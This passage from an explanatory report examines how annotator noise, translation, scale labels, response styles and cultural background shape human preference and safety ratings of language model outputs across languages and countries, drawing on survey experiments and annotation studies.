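Δu is the difference in appeal between the two answers, and s is how consistently annotators act on that difference. In the earlier formula, Δu was the whole sum. When s is zero, annotators are equally likely to pick either answer, and when it is very large, they nearly always pick the one that appeals to them more.

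Suppose two groups prefer the frank answer by the same amount, Δu = 1. The first group reads clear answers and has s = 1, so it chooses the frank answer σ(1) = 73% of the time. The second reads muddled answers and has s = 0.4, so it chooses the frank answer σ(0.4) = 60% of the time. The second group looks more moderate even though its preference is just as strong.

The 60% share could come from noise or from a milder preference, since a group with s = 1 and Δu = 0.4 would produce the same result. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states the general rule that choices between two answers reveal only the ratio of the difference in appeal to the noise, because multiplying both by the same number leaves every probability unchanged.

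When two answers are nearly identical, Δu shrinks and the shares move closer to 50%. In *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (2026), native speakers of eight languages compared spoken-language systems with a baseline. They disagreed strongly about GPT-Audio, and the paper attributes this disagreement to the similar quality of GPT-Audio's and the baseline's answers.

Annotators who dislike both answers need a way to say so. Visitors to Chatbot Arena can vote that both are bad, and in the data that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analysed, they did so in 17.2% of votes on English prompts and 18.6% on Chinese ones. This small difference may reflect different prompts or models. But a study that forces a choice records dislike of both answers as a weak preference for one, and does so more often in languages where the model writes badly.

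For a given Δu, noise pulls the share towards 50% but can't move it past that point. If 73% of one group and 40% of another choose the frank answer, noise alone is a poor explanation. Noise that is equally strong on every prompt should also pull all the shares towards 50%. With s = 0.4, a 90% majority becomes 71%, and a 27% minority becomes 40%. If one group's shares are closer to 50% than another's on some prompts but further from it on others, the groups probably differ in something other than noise.

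The clue is less reliable when people within a group disagree and some feel more strongly than others, because noise can then reverse the majority even though nobody's values have changed. Suppose 60% of a group mildly prefer the frank answer (Δu = 0.5) and 40% strongly prefer the tactful one (Δu = −3). With s = 5, the frank answer gets 55% of the votes. With s = 1, choices are noisier and it gets 39%, because noise affects people with mild preferences much more than people with strong ones.

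There is little direct evidence on how much consistency differs between languages. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) used model judges' scores to predict human votes in Chatbot Arena, and estimated how strongly the votes followed the scores in each of 13 languages. The estimates were stable across languages with plenty of training text. Agreement between judges and people ranged from 61% to 84%, and the estimates were noisiest in the languages with the least text. These figures reflect both how consistent the voters were and how well the judges predicted their taste, so they are only a rough guide to s.

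More detailed choice data can help separate taste from consistency. *Robustly estimating the marginal likelihood for cognitive models via importance sampling* (2019) uses a model of choice with a separate parameter for each. Lower consistency shrinks the weights on every attribute together, whereas a difference in taste changes some weights relative to others. If the second group puts less weight on frankness, accuracy and fluency alike, lower consistency is a plausible explanation, but it cannot fully explain a drop in the weight on frankness alone.

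*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes a simpler model that estimates each annotator's consistency but assumes that all annotators share the same underlying scores for the answers. If a developer pools two language groups with different values, the smaller group's choices will fit the shared scores badly. The model will then rate that group's members as inconsistent and give their votes less weight, even if they chose carefully.

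## Does the same person judge differently when the task is in another language?

The language of the task can change ratings even when the texts being rated are identical. Annotators have to interpret a question such as "Which answer is more helpful?" and often place their opinion on a labelled scale, using either a translation or a second language. Survey researchers have studied the effects of translation and second-language use by giving bilingual people a questionnaire in one of their languages, or in one and then the other.

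### The same opinion, a different rating

In symbols, measurement invariance is the condition

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Among people with the same attitude, the distribution of ratings should be the same in every group. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, take this condition from a 1993 paper by Meredith and call it necessary for comparing groups. If it fails, either the test is faulty or the trait itself differs between the groups.

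Researchers often test the condition with a simple model of each rating:

X = α + λ·ξ + ε

Here α is a starting level, λ is how strongly ratings follow the attitude, and ε is random noise. Suppose both groups of annotators value the frank answer in the café example equally, at ξ = 4. With α = 1 and λ = 1, the first group's scores average 5. If more demanding scale labels in the second language lower α to 0.5, the second group's scores average 4.5, although its opinion is the same.

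A difference in λ distorts the comparison more. With α = 1 and λ = 0.5, the second group would give an average rating of 3 to an answer it valued at 4, and 2 to an answer it valued at 2. The first group would give them 5 and 3. The second group would therefore seem both harsher and less able to tell the answers apart.

Translating the word "helpful" can break invariance even when annotators don't use a rating scale. Suppose 80% of each group think the frank answer is more informative, but only 30% think it is more supportive. In the first language, 80% of annotators take "helpful" to mean informative and the rest take it to mean supportive. In the second language, only 40% take the translated word to mean informative. The frank answer then gets 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70% of the votes in the first language, and 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50% in the second. The two groups judge the answers the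 same way on both qualities, so the 20-point gap comes entirely from how they interpret "helpful".

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that personalising the model may be appropriate if annotators hold different values, but that the developer should improve the question if they interpret the criterion differently. In the example, a separate reward model for the second group would learn to favour tact because of one translator's word choice.

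The translator's word may not be an accident, since the usual word for "helpful" may lean towards support because speakers of that language expect support from a helper. The developer can check this by asking annotators which answer is more informative, which is more supportive, and which they would rather receive. If the second group chooses the supportive answer on the last question too, the preference is more likely to be real.

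### Labels that don't match

Common scale labels differ in strength between languages. *Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) cites a study that estimated the strength of such labels as numbers. In English, "good" scored 74 and "very good" 87, while their Japanese equivalents scored 91 and 101, so the Japanese for "good" was stronger than the English "very good". If annotators treated these values as minimums, an answer they rated 80 would earn "good" in English but not in Japanese.

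In a chapter of *The Essential Role of Language in Survey Research* (Sha and Gabel, 2020), Lee, Hu and colleagues give similar examples from national surveys. On a scale from "excellent" to "poor", the label "fair" became "average" in Chinese and "somewhat poor" in Swedish.

One study tested translated scales with data from an American survey of 2002 and 2003. The survey's organisers had identified 332 Latino respondents who spoke English and Spanish about equally often, and had randomly assigned them to an interview in English (182 people) or Spanish (150 people). Because the language was assigned at random, any consistent difference in the answers should come from the language of the interview and not from the people.

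| English label | Spanish label | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | *excelente* | Six on ability in English and Spanish | More common in English interviews on five of the six |
| Strongly agree | *mayormente de acuerdo* | Ten on family closeness | More common in Spanish interviews on all ten, by 1 to 15 points |
| Rarely | *casi nunca* | Four on demands from people they knew | Average relative difference of 41% |
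| Rarely | *pocas veces* | Four on immigration and discrimination | Average relative difference of 22% |
| Some | *algo* | Seven on the effects of a terrorist attack | Average relative difference of 31% |
| Some | *regular* | Four on relying on people they knew | Average relative difference of 21% |

The relative difference is the gap between the shares of people choosing an option in Spanish and in English, divided by the English share. Lee and colleagues conclude that *pocas veces* ("few times") is a better translation of "rarely" than *casi nunca* ("almost never"). But the two translations appeared in different questions, which weakens the evidence. People may answer questions about discrimination more similarly in the two languages than questions about demands from friends, regardless of the translation.

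The largest difference on the family questions was for "Things work well for us as a family". In Spanish, 69.7% chose the strongest form of agreement, compared with 54.9% in English. Lee and colleagues suggest that speaking Spanish may have evoked a habit of giving strong answers, or the high value that many Latino families place on closeness. But the Spanish option used *mayormente*, which usually means "mostly" and is milder than "strongly". Someone who somewhat agreed in English could therefore have chosen the top option in Spanish without agreeing any more than before.

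The results for "excellent" also fit poorly with a general habit of giving strong answers in Spanish. That label was at the end of its scale too, yet people rating their skills in both languages chose it more often when asked in English. The same was true of questions about physical and mental health. Differences in the strength of the labels could explain all these results, though family values may also have contributed to the answers about family.

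The family answers were equally consistent in both languages. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a person's answers to related questions agree, was 0.93 in each. A developer who checked only for consistency would have missed that the Spanish answers were more favourable on every question.

People aged 30 or under made up 44% of those interviewed in English and 34% of those interviewed in Spanish, perhaps because more young people gave up during the Spanish interview. Lee and colleagues adjusted for age and other characteristics but did not try to separate the effects of translation from those of culture.

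### Do English questionnaires hide national differences?

People also differ in how they use a rating scale, whatever the question. Harzing and colleagues describe several of these response styles, including acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Some people favour the ends of a scale and others the middle. Earlier research found more extreme answers in Latin America and more answers near the middle in East Asia. These habits may be cultural, but they are not opinions about the thing someone is rating.

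An analyst can try to remove response styles afterwards, for example by subtracting each annotator's average score, but this can also remove real differences. A group may have a high average because its members agree too readily or because they like the answers, and the average doesn't show which.

The language of a questionnaire may change these habits. *Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?* (Harzing, 2005) compared the answers of 3,419 business students in 24 countries where English was not the students' usual language of response. Half received the questionnaire in English and half in their own language. It had 42 statements about cultural values, 18 questions about the ideal job and eight about reasons for choosing courses. Students could not choose their language, and the analysis controlled for age, gender and how often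 they read English.

Harzing measured differences between countries with F, a statistic that compares how far apart the countries' averages are with how much answers vary within each country. F was lower in English for 64 of the 68 questions, and significantly lower for 58 of them. On the face of it, answering in English makes people from different countries look more alike.

One possible reason is cultural accommodation, in which people shift their answers towards the culture they associate with the language. When answering in English, a Brazilian and a Japanese student would both move towards English-speaking norms, and so towards each other. The effect was slightly stronger for values and ideal jobs than for choosing courses, as this explanation predicts.

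Another possibility is that people give cautious answers in a language they know less well. Harzing later found that people gave more middle answers on English questionnaires and more extreme answers on questionnaires in their native language. People with better English gave fewer middle answers.

Only some kinds of caution would lower F, though. If every student moved each answer a quarter of the way towards the middle, differences between countries and variation within them would shrink by the same proportion, and F would stay the same. F would generally fall if some students chose the midpoint whatever they thought, because this would reduce differences between countries more than variation within them.

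Some of the extra differences between countries in the native-language questionnaires may come from translation faults, which the English version avoided. Harzing argues that such faults would have little effect across 68 questions and 24 countries. That would hold for an average, because faults in opposite directions tend to cancel. But F depends on how far apart the countries are, and unrelated translation faults will usually push their averages further apart.

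This matters for preference datasets such as PRISM, which is almost entirely in English, and Community Alignment, whose annotators read their instructions in English. If English evokes a shared outlook or makes people cautious, these datasets may understate cultural differences. But if bad translation causes native-language questionnaires to exaggerate those differences, English data may give the better estimate. Harzing's comparison can't distinguish between these possibilities, because both would lower F in English.

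### Ranking instead of rating

Asking people to rank options removes several response styles, because nobody can agree with every option or put them all in the middle. Harzing and colleagues tested this in two studies with 1,965 undergraduates and 1,714 MBA students in 16 countries. They compared five-point scales, seven-point scales, and short scenarios about problems at work for which students ranked their three favourite solutions. Seven-point scales reduced both response styles and the effect of language, and ranking generally worked even better.

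In *Language effects in international mail surveys*, a summary of her own research, Harzing (2022) reports that when students ranked solutions, answering in English reduced the differences between countries only very slightly, and the reduction was significant for only a quarter of the solutions. A later analysis of six leadership scenarios, such as resolving conflict and helping someone save face, found significant differences between countries, but almost no significant differences within countries between answers in English and in the native language.

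These scenarios resemble preference annotation more closely than the other surveys do, because the students, like an annotator in the café example, read about a concrete problem and chose among several ways to handle it. The results suggest that comparative choices can show cultural differences with little interference from the language of the task.

There are two reasons for caution. The ranking task came with a concrete scenario, whereas the rating questions may have been more abstract, so the scenario could explain some of the difference. The samples may also have been too small to detect modest shifts within one country. The 2009 study had about 107 MBA students per country. If half answered in each language, the shares choosing a solution would have to differ by about 20 percentage points to be significant on a standard test.

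The simple rating model shows why comparisons help. If an annotator values answer A at ξ_A and answer B at ξ_B, their scores, leaving out noise, are

α + λ·ξ_A and α + λ·ξ_B

As long as λ is positive, A gets the higher score whenever the annotator values it more. A generous annotator and a harsh one will therefore make the same choice, and so will people using stronger or weaker translations of "good". Their average scores could still differ a lot.

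Comparison doesn't solve every problem. If "helpful" means informative in one language and supportive in the other, annotators compare the answers on different qualities in each language, so ξ_A and ξ_B themselves change. Someone who struggles with the language may also misunderstand an answer or choose almost at random, whatever the format.

Many preference tasks still include part of a rating scale, because they ask whether an answer is "slightly better" or "much better". People who avoid extremes will choose "slightly", and the two labels may differ in strength once translated. A habit of choosing middle options is another possible reason the multilingual ratings in *HelpSteer3-Preference* clustered around the centre. A tie option also lets cautious annotators avoid choosing. Developers comparing language groups should therefore trust which answer won more than how strongly annotators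 said they preferred it.

### Two opinions in one person

Some psychologists believe that bilingual people think differently in another language, whereas mismatched labels and cautious answers can occur without any such change. They describe cultural frame switching, in which people who have absorbed two cultures draw on different values and associations depending on which culture the situation brings to mind. The language of a questionnaire may be enough to cause the switch.

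Peytcheva (2020), in *The effect of language of survey administration on the response formation process*, notes that people who choose to answer in their mother tongue may differ in education or acculturation from those who choose the mainstream language. But she argues that self-selection is probably not the only reason answers differ between language versions of a survey.

Peytcheva divides answering a question into four stages and argues that language can affect each one. People work out what the question means, recall relevant information and form a judgement, fit the judgement to the available options, and edit the answer to make it socially acceptable. A woman who speaks Hindi with her family and English at work might think of a cousin's failed shop when she reads the café prompt in Hindi, and of a colleague's business plan when she reads it in English. She might also hesitate to approve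 of blunt criticism in Hindi, the language in which she learned to respect her elders.

Some evidence supports parts of this account. Peytcheva cites a 1965 study of Greek students at an American school in Greece, who answered the same attitude questions in Greek and English. Their answers in the two languages agreed closely on subjects where the two cultures had similar ideas of what was desirable, but much less closely where those ideas differed. Bad translation would not obviously produce that pattern. Still, she calls the framework as a whole "largely speculative" because the existing survey data don't allow a direct test of it. Some of its evidence comes from tasks and languages unlike those in most surveys.

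In *Exploring Language Effects in Cross-cultural Survey Research*, Zavala-Rojas (2018) looked for frame switching in political opinions. In the Netherlands, 255 bilingual people answered questions in Dutch about their trust in institutions, their satisfaction with politics and the economy, and how much change each needed. After some unrelated questions, they answered the first ones again in Arabic, English, German, Papiamento or Turkish.

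She first tested measurement invariance by checking whether α and λ were the same in Dutch and the other languages, and found no significant difference. But she treated differences in α as important only if they exceeded 5% of the scale. The sample was also too small to analyse the five languages separately, so a fault in the Turkish questionnaire, which 55 people answered, could have gone unnoticed in the combined data.

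Zavala-Rojas then estimated the correlation between people's underlying opinions in the two languages, after allowing for random error in individual questions. If language made no difference and opinions stayed fixed, the correlation would be 1.

| Opinion | Correlation between Dutch and the other language |
|---|---|
| Trust in institutions | 0.78 |
| Need for change in institutions | 0.64 |
| Satisfaction with politics and the economy | 0.79 |
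| Need for change in politics and the economy | 0.71 |

The averages differed little between languages. Trust in institutions and the need to change them showed no significant difference. Satisfaction with politics and the economy averaged 3.61 in Dutch and 3.87 in the other language, on a scale from 0 to 10, while the perceived need for change averaged 6.98 in Dutch and 6.81 in the other language. A joint test of those last two differences was significant, but Zavala-Rojas considered them too small to matter.

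She interprets the low correlations as evidence of frame switching and suggests that bilingual people may be able to express two opinions on some subjects. Her data can't establish this. Everyone answered in Dutch first and nobody answered twice in Dutch, so the effect of language can't be separated from that of repetition. Some people may have been bored the second time or changed their minds, and might have given different answers in any language. On the other hand, remembering their first answers would have made people more consistent, so the study may also understate the effect of language.

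A low correlation with equal averages matters more for personalising models than for comparing groups. Suppose 60% of a bilingual group choose the frank answer in Hindi and 60% in English, but 15% of the group switch from frank to tactful when the language changes and another 15% switch the other way. A comparison of group percentages would be unaffected, but a model personalised from the annotators' choices in Hindi would get the preferences of 30% of them wrong when they used it in English.

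### Why did the answer change?

When a bilingual person's answer changes with the language, the translation may be flawed, the person may understand one language less well, or the language may have evoked a different cultural outlook. Randomly assigning the language shows that the language version made a difference, but not why. The details of the change sometimes make one explanation more likely.

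A mistranslated label should affect every question that uses it, including questions on neutral subjects. The results for "excellent" fit this pattern, since English also produced higher ratings for language ability and health. Zavala-Rojas cites two earlier studies that found no language effect on questions about physical and mental health, which makes it less likely that people generally view those subjects differently in Spanish.

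Weaker comprehension should lead to more middle answers or less consistent choices, with smaller effects among people who know the language well. Frame switching, in which a language brings out the cultural outlook associated with it, should have the most effect where the two cultures' norms differ and among people who have absorbed both cultures. Zavala-Rojas cites research suggesting that it doesn't happen in people who learned a second language without absorbing its culture.

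In practice these patterns overlap. Two cultures may judge statements about duty to one's parents differently, but such statements are also harder to translate than a question about choosing a course. People who know English well have often spent more time among English speakers, so they may be more familiar with English-speaking norms as well as more confident in English. Finding that language effects vary with topic or proficiency is therefore limited evidence about whether culture or language causes them.

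All these experiments were surveys, and none asked people to choose between a language model's answers. Describing how close your family is, or how much you trust parliament, depends heavily on memory and self-image. Annotators have the candidate answers in front of them, so the language of the task may affect their judgement less. The bilingual check in *PolyGuard* found that few verdicts changed, but it tested judgements of harm, not preference.

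The explanations also have different consequences for annotators who speak only one language. A badly translated scale will distort their ratings as it does a bilingual person's. Weaker comprehension should not affect them when they work in their own language, though it may affect Italian or Hindi speakers who read English instructions. An outlook evoked by Hindi is harder to classify, because people who speak only Hindi have no second language in which to judge differently.

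If speaking Hindi changes people's outlook, the ratings used to build a Hindi chatbot should reflect that change, because users will bring the same outlook to their conversations. But the change is a problem for a researcher who wants to know what Indians value. If bilingual Indians prefer tact in Hindi and frankness in English, neither is obviously the true preference, and the researcher should report each one with the language in which people expressed it.

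## What do people from different countries disagree on when all read the same English text?

If people in Nigeria, India and the United States all read the same English text, differences in their ratings can't come from a bad translation or a model that writes worse in one language than another. In the café example, every annotator would see the same frank answer and the same tactful one, including any mistakes and clumsy phrases.

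People can read the same words differently. A phrase that grates on an American may sound fine to someone who learned English at school, and an idiom softens a blunt remark only for readers who know it. So Δfluency and Δcompetence, which depend on how an answer strikes the annotator, can still differ between countries.

People in the studies below judged whether a text is offensive, hateful or unsafe, not which of two answers is better. The closest evidence on preference comes from the Community Alignment survey, in which Indians who read in English probably chose the model's default answer less often than Americans did.

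### The same comments in 21 countries

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) and *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) report on the same 4,309 people in 21 countries, so they count as one study. Each person rated 40 of 4,554 English social media comments on a scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Half of the comments were likely to divide annotators, 40% mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation, and 10% expressed moral sentiments. Ratings from China, Brazil and Egypt differed significantly from the others.

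The researchers grouped the countries into eight regions. To measure how much a region matters, they used an index from Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*:

GAI = agreement within a group ÷ agreement between the group and everyone else

A value of 1 means that people agree with members of their own group no more than with outsiders. To check whether a higher value could be due to chance, the method reshuffles the raters' group labels many times and recalculates the index each time.

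| Region | Agreement within the region | Agreement with outsiders | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| Indian cultural sphere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

Region had a clear but small effect in the first three rows. Agreement between two North Americans was only 0.14, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the disagreement was between people from the same region, although choosing divisive comments lowered agreement everywhere.

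Weaker comprehension could hide a shared outlook within India or the Sinosphere, where the values are near 1. If people in a region often misread the comments, agreement within the region falls more than agreement with outsiders, because both raters in a pair may have misread the text.

Verdicts on single comments are less reliable than these averages. Davani and colleagues list three comments that four regions judged offensive and four did not, including one about transgender athletes. But some comments had only three raters per region. If opinion on a comment were evenly divided in every region, each region's majority would be a coin toss, and the eight regions would split four to four 27% of the time. Among thousands of divisive comments, many such splits would occur by chance.

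### How much do moral values explain?

The participants also completed a questionnaire on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), authority, loyalty and purity. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* found that concerns about care and purity helped explain the regional differences statistically.

Davani and colleagues also grouped participants by moral values into six clusters and calculated the same index for each. The index ranged from 0.75 to 1.46, a wider spread than for the regions. In the cluster at 0.75, whose members endorsed the moral statements least, people agreed about what was offensive more with outsiders than with one another. So people who give similar answers to moral questions don't reliably agree on what is offensive.

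Response styles may explain some of the link between moral concerns and offence. One cluster, mostly people from the Indian cultural sphere, sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries, agreed strongly with the statements on all six concerns. They may hold strong moral views, or they may tend to agree with statements and choose high numbers, which could also raise their offensiveness ratings. But a general habit would not obviously link offence to care and purity in particular, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

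### Judging whether a chatbot is safe

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Each was rated by 60 to 70 people from a pool of 173 in the United States and India.

*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) analysed 96 of these raters, 52 in India and 44 in the United States. For each conversation, it measured the distance between two people's answers to 24 safety questions, which is zero if all their answers match. The average distance was 0.0297 between two Americans and 0.0644 between two Indians. If the distance is the share of entries that differ in the researchers' coding, two Americans typically gave different answers to about one of the 24 questions and two Indians to just over two.

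The raters came from two recruitment pools, which made almost as much difference as country:

| Average distance between raters | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.0183 | 0.0433 |
| India | 0.0454 | 0.0817 |

Indians from Pool 1 disagreed among themselves about as much as Americans from Pool 2. A study that recruited Indians only from Pool 1 and Americans only from Pool 2 would have found hardly any difference between the countries, and one that did the reverse would have exaggerated the difference. However, Pool 2 had only 12 raters per country, and the paper reports the difference between the pools as significant in its abstract but not significant in its results section.

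These distances show how much people within each country disagreed, not which country called more answers unsafe. The Indian raters may have held more varied views, found the English harder, or worked less carefully. Some raters were also inconsistent over time. Of the 19 people who rated conversations in two rounds four months apart, 11 contradicted themselves at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times.

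Tone can be hard to judge even in simple English. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well language models simulate people's answers, reproduces a DICES conversation in which the user gives short replies and the chatbot says the user doesn't have to talk to it. One rater might take the chatbot's remark as considerate and another as sulky.

Some evidence suggests that weaker comprehension can't explain all the differences. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) combined these ratings with those of another American group, giving 252 raters in total. As conversations became more harmful, South Asian raters' judgements changed more than those of most other ethnic groups. Raters who often misunderstood the conversations would probably respond less to their severity. But this comparison is by ethnicity rather than country, and some of the South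 Asian raters may have lived in the United States.

### Six volunteers and 1,095 dialogues

A more recent study found a much larger gap but used far fewer annotators. *DIASAFETY-CC* (Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar) had three volunteers from Nigeria and three from India relabel 1,095 short English dialogues that already had labels from a Western project. The original labels marked 46% of the dialogues as unsafe, while the volunteers' combined labels marked 88%.

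Part of the increase comes from how the researchers combined the votes. A dialogue counted as unsafe if at least three of the six volunteers said so, so ties counted as unsafe. If each volunteer had decided by tossing a coin, this rule would have marked 66% of dialogues as unsafe.

The original labels are also a poor measure of Western opinion, because classifiers produced them for two of the five categories, which cover about half of the dialogues, and people checked only 200 examples. But the gap remains without those two categories. In the other 542 dialogues, the share marked unsafe rose from 49% to 95%.

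The volunteers' written reasons suggest that they applied a stricter standard. They often called an answer unsafe because the chatbot didn't challenge a user's prejudice, even if the answer was polite. They may have held different values, or they may have been stricter in reading the guidelines, which counted agreement with a toxic message as unsafe.

In one dialogue, the chatbot made a sarcastic remark about opponents of abortion. The original label was "safe", but all six volunteers chose "unsafe". Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the volunteers missed the humour. Yet one Nigerian volunteer objected that the sarcasm could upset people, so at least that person had understood it.

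Six people can't represent Nigeria and India. All six had university degrees, and four lived outside their country of birth. The three Nigerians agreed with one another only slightly (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.19, compared with 0.42 among the three Indians and 0.32 among all six), so replacing one of them could have changed many of Nigeria's verdicts.

### Five countries that use English

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduced CREHate, a set of 1,580 online posts. Annotators in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled each post as hate speech or not. English is an official or widely used language in all five countries, which should reduce comprehension problems, though not everyone in Singapore or South Africa speaks it as a first language.

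Five people from each country judged each post, and the majority decided the country's label. All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts. The disagreement on the rest may not all be cultural, because on contested posts a different five people from the same country could easily produce a different majority.

Lee and colleagues therefore compared the countries with groups of five drawn at random from all the annotators. Two random groups agreed on 81% of posts, while two countries agreed on 78.8% on average. Country added only about two percentage points to the 19% disagreement between random groups. But agreement varied by pair. Australia and Britain agreed on 83.7% of posts, while Singapore and South Africa agreed on 74.0%. Agreement between random groups had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the Singapore–South Africa figure.

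Recruitment could explain some of the disagreement. Singapore's labels tended to differ the most, and it was the only country where the researchers recruited through Tictag. Americans came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and the rest from Prolific. British and American annotators agreed more than random groups did, so using a different platform doesn't always produce different labels. But the platform's effect in Singapore can't be separated from the country's. Ages also differed, with people in their twenties making up 73% of the South African annotators, 60% of the Singaporean and 3% of the American.

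Lee and colleagues report that countries further apart on a standard index of cultural distance agreed less, with a correlation of −0.66. This correlation depends heavily on Singapore, because its distance from each of the other four countries was between 2.2 and 3.8, while every other pair was below 0.5. Among Singapore's four pairings, agreement was lowest with South Africa, although South Africa was the closest to it on the index.

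The instructions may also have changed the gap, because annotators were asked to consider how people of their nationality would judge each post. Annotators who think their compatriots are more easily offended than they are would label posts by that belief instead of their own reaction, so the labels may partly reflect national stereotypes.

Annotators also had trouble with local references. On posts from South Africa, Australians answered "I don't know" 14.0% of the time and Britons 12.5%, compared with 4.3% for South Africans. Annotators from different countries agreed less often on posts gathered from particular countries (76%) than on posts from an older, mostly American collection (80%). When two of the researchers examined 400 disputed posts, they most often attributed the disagreement to sarcasm, followed by personal bias on divisive topics.

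One racist joke in the collection depends on knowing that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York. A majority of annotators in every country except South Africa called it hate speech. Some of the South African annotators probably missed the reference. A greater tolerance of racism seems an unlikely reason, since 77% of the South African annotators were Black.

### Who can take part in English?

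Studies in English can only include people who read English. Outside English-speaking countries, these people tend to have more schooling and higher incomes than their compatriots, and they are more likely to watch American films or work for international companies. Their opinions may therefore be closer to Americans', which would make the measured gap between the countries too small. Some of the survey experiments suggest that answering in English may also shift people's judgements.

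The 21-country study accepted only people who reported reading and writing English very well. It also removed anyone who rated as offensive any of five comments that the researchers considered harmless. The second criterion probably excluded some people who had misunderstood the comments, but it could also have excluded people who understood them and were offended.

Relaxing the English requirement would bring in more typical Indians or Brazilians, but also more people who miss idioms and insults. Asking them to report what they don't understand only partly helps. In the 21-country study, people in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose "I do not understand this message" about 6% of the time, while those in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa chose it about 2% of the time. Americans probably didn't understand English comments less well than people in China did. They may have been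 more willing to admit confusion, or better at noticing that they had missed a meaning. The study dropped these answers, but misunderstandings that people didn't notice or report stayed in the data.

### Neither a lower nor an upper limit

Even when everyone reads the same English text, the measured gap between countries can be larger than the actual cultural difference. Selecting fluent English speakers shrinks the gap, but misreading can widen it by more.

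Suppose 60% of Americans prefer the frank answer in the café example, and 40% of all Indians would prefer it if they read an equivalent text. The true gap is 20 points. But suppose 50% of Indians fluent enough in English to take part prefer the frank answer. If they all understand the English text perfectly, the measured gap will be 10 points.

Now suppose the frank answer warns that the friend could "lose her shirt". Some Indian annotators don't know the idiom, find the remark crude and choose the tactful answer. If a fifth of those who would have chosen the frank answer switch for this reason, its support falls from 50% to 40%, and the study finds the right gap by accident. If half of them switch, support falls to 25% and the gap grows to 35 points.

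Either fault can widen or narrow the gap. If the idiom had concealed an insult, annotators who missed it would have liked the frank answer more, and the gap would have shrunk. If English-speaking Indians were more secular than both Americans and other Indians, recruiting them could create a difference over religious advice that didn't exist between the two populations. The choice of recruitment pool can also widen or narrow the gap. Unless researchers know the direction and rough size of each fault, they can't tell whether a gap measured in English is larger or smaller than the true one.

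We can also infer little about preferences between answers from the size of a gap in offence ratings. Researchers often choose contested posts or provoke a chatbot on purpose, whereas most everyday prompts are less divisive. Scores on an offensiveness scale also depend on response styles, which matter less when people choose between two answers. But safety ratings can also miss disagreement, because people may agree that both answers about the café are harmless and still disagree about which is better.

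### One language with several home countries

A better comparison would use a language that people in several countries speak from childhood. Mexicans and Argentinians can read the same Spanish without a proficiency test, so a study could recruit a much broader range of people with fewer comprehension problems. The same could be done with Portuguese in Brazil and Portugal, or French in France and Quebec. In much of West Africa, however, many people learn French at school, so a study in French would again select people by education.

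Choosing which variety of Spanish to use is difficult. Most Argentinians call a friend *vos*, while most Mexicans say *tú*. *Coger*, the ordinary verb for "take" in Spain, is obscene in Argentina and Mexico. If the frank answer uses the Mexican form and the tactful one needs no pronoun, Argentinians may find the frank answer slightly foreign and choose the tactful one more often. Writing the answers in each country's own variety would avoid this, but the two groups would no longer read the same text.

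Readers across the Arab world share Modern Standard Arabic as a written language, but they grow up speaking regional dialects. Advice to a friend about her café could sound stiff in the standard language. If it sounds equally stiff in Egypt and Morocco, a comparison between the two countries may still be fair, but answers that depend on warmth would do worse in both than they would in dialect.

The preference datasets described earlier don't allow this comparison in any of these four languages, because they either take a language's speakers from one country or don't group them by country. CREHate is closer to the right design, but it covers hate speech. Lee and colleagues suggest extending their approach to Spanish and mention an earlier hate speech dataset from Chile. Its creators tested how well a classifier transferred to another Spanish dataset, not whether annotators from different Spanish-speaking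 countries judged the same posts differently.

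## How can a new study tell cultural differences from language effects?

Recruiting people who share a first language works for comparing Mexico with Argentina, but not India with the United States. To find out whether Hindi-speaking Indians really prefer tact in the café example, a researcher has to vary country, language and translation separately, which requires combining several changes to the usual study.

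### Assign bilingual people to a language at random

A crossed design varies language and cultural background independently. The researcher recruits people in both countries who read Hindi and English well, then randomly assigns each person one version to judge. The table uses invented numbers to show what share of people would choose the frank answer under each of two explanations.

| Group | If the Hindi text causes the gap | If values cause the gap |
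|---|---|---|
| Americans reading English | 60% | 60% |
| Americans reading Hindi | 45% | 60% |
| Indians reading English | 60% | 45% |
| Indians reading Hindi | 45% | 45% |

An ordinary study includes only Americans reading English and Indians reading Hindi, so it finds 60% and 45% whether the difference comes from culture or language. To tell which, researchers also need the other two groups, Americans reading Hindi and Indians reading English.

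Randomly assigning annotators within a country to different languages measures the whole effect of changing the language, as in the survey experiments with bilingual people. That effect can include translation faults, weaker comprehension and an outlook that the language evokes. Comparing Indians with Americans in the same language removes differences between the texts, though people in one country may still read that language better.

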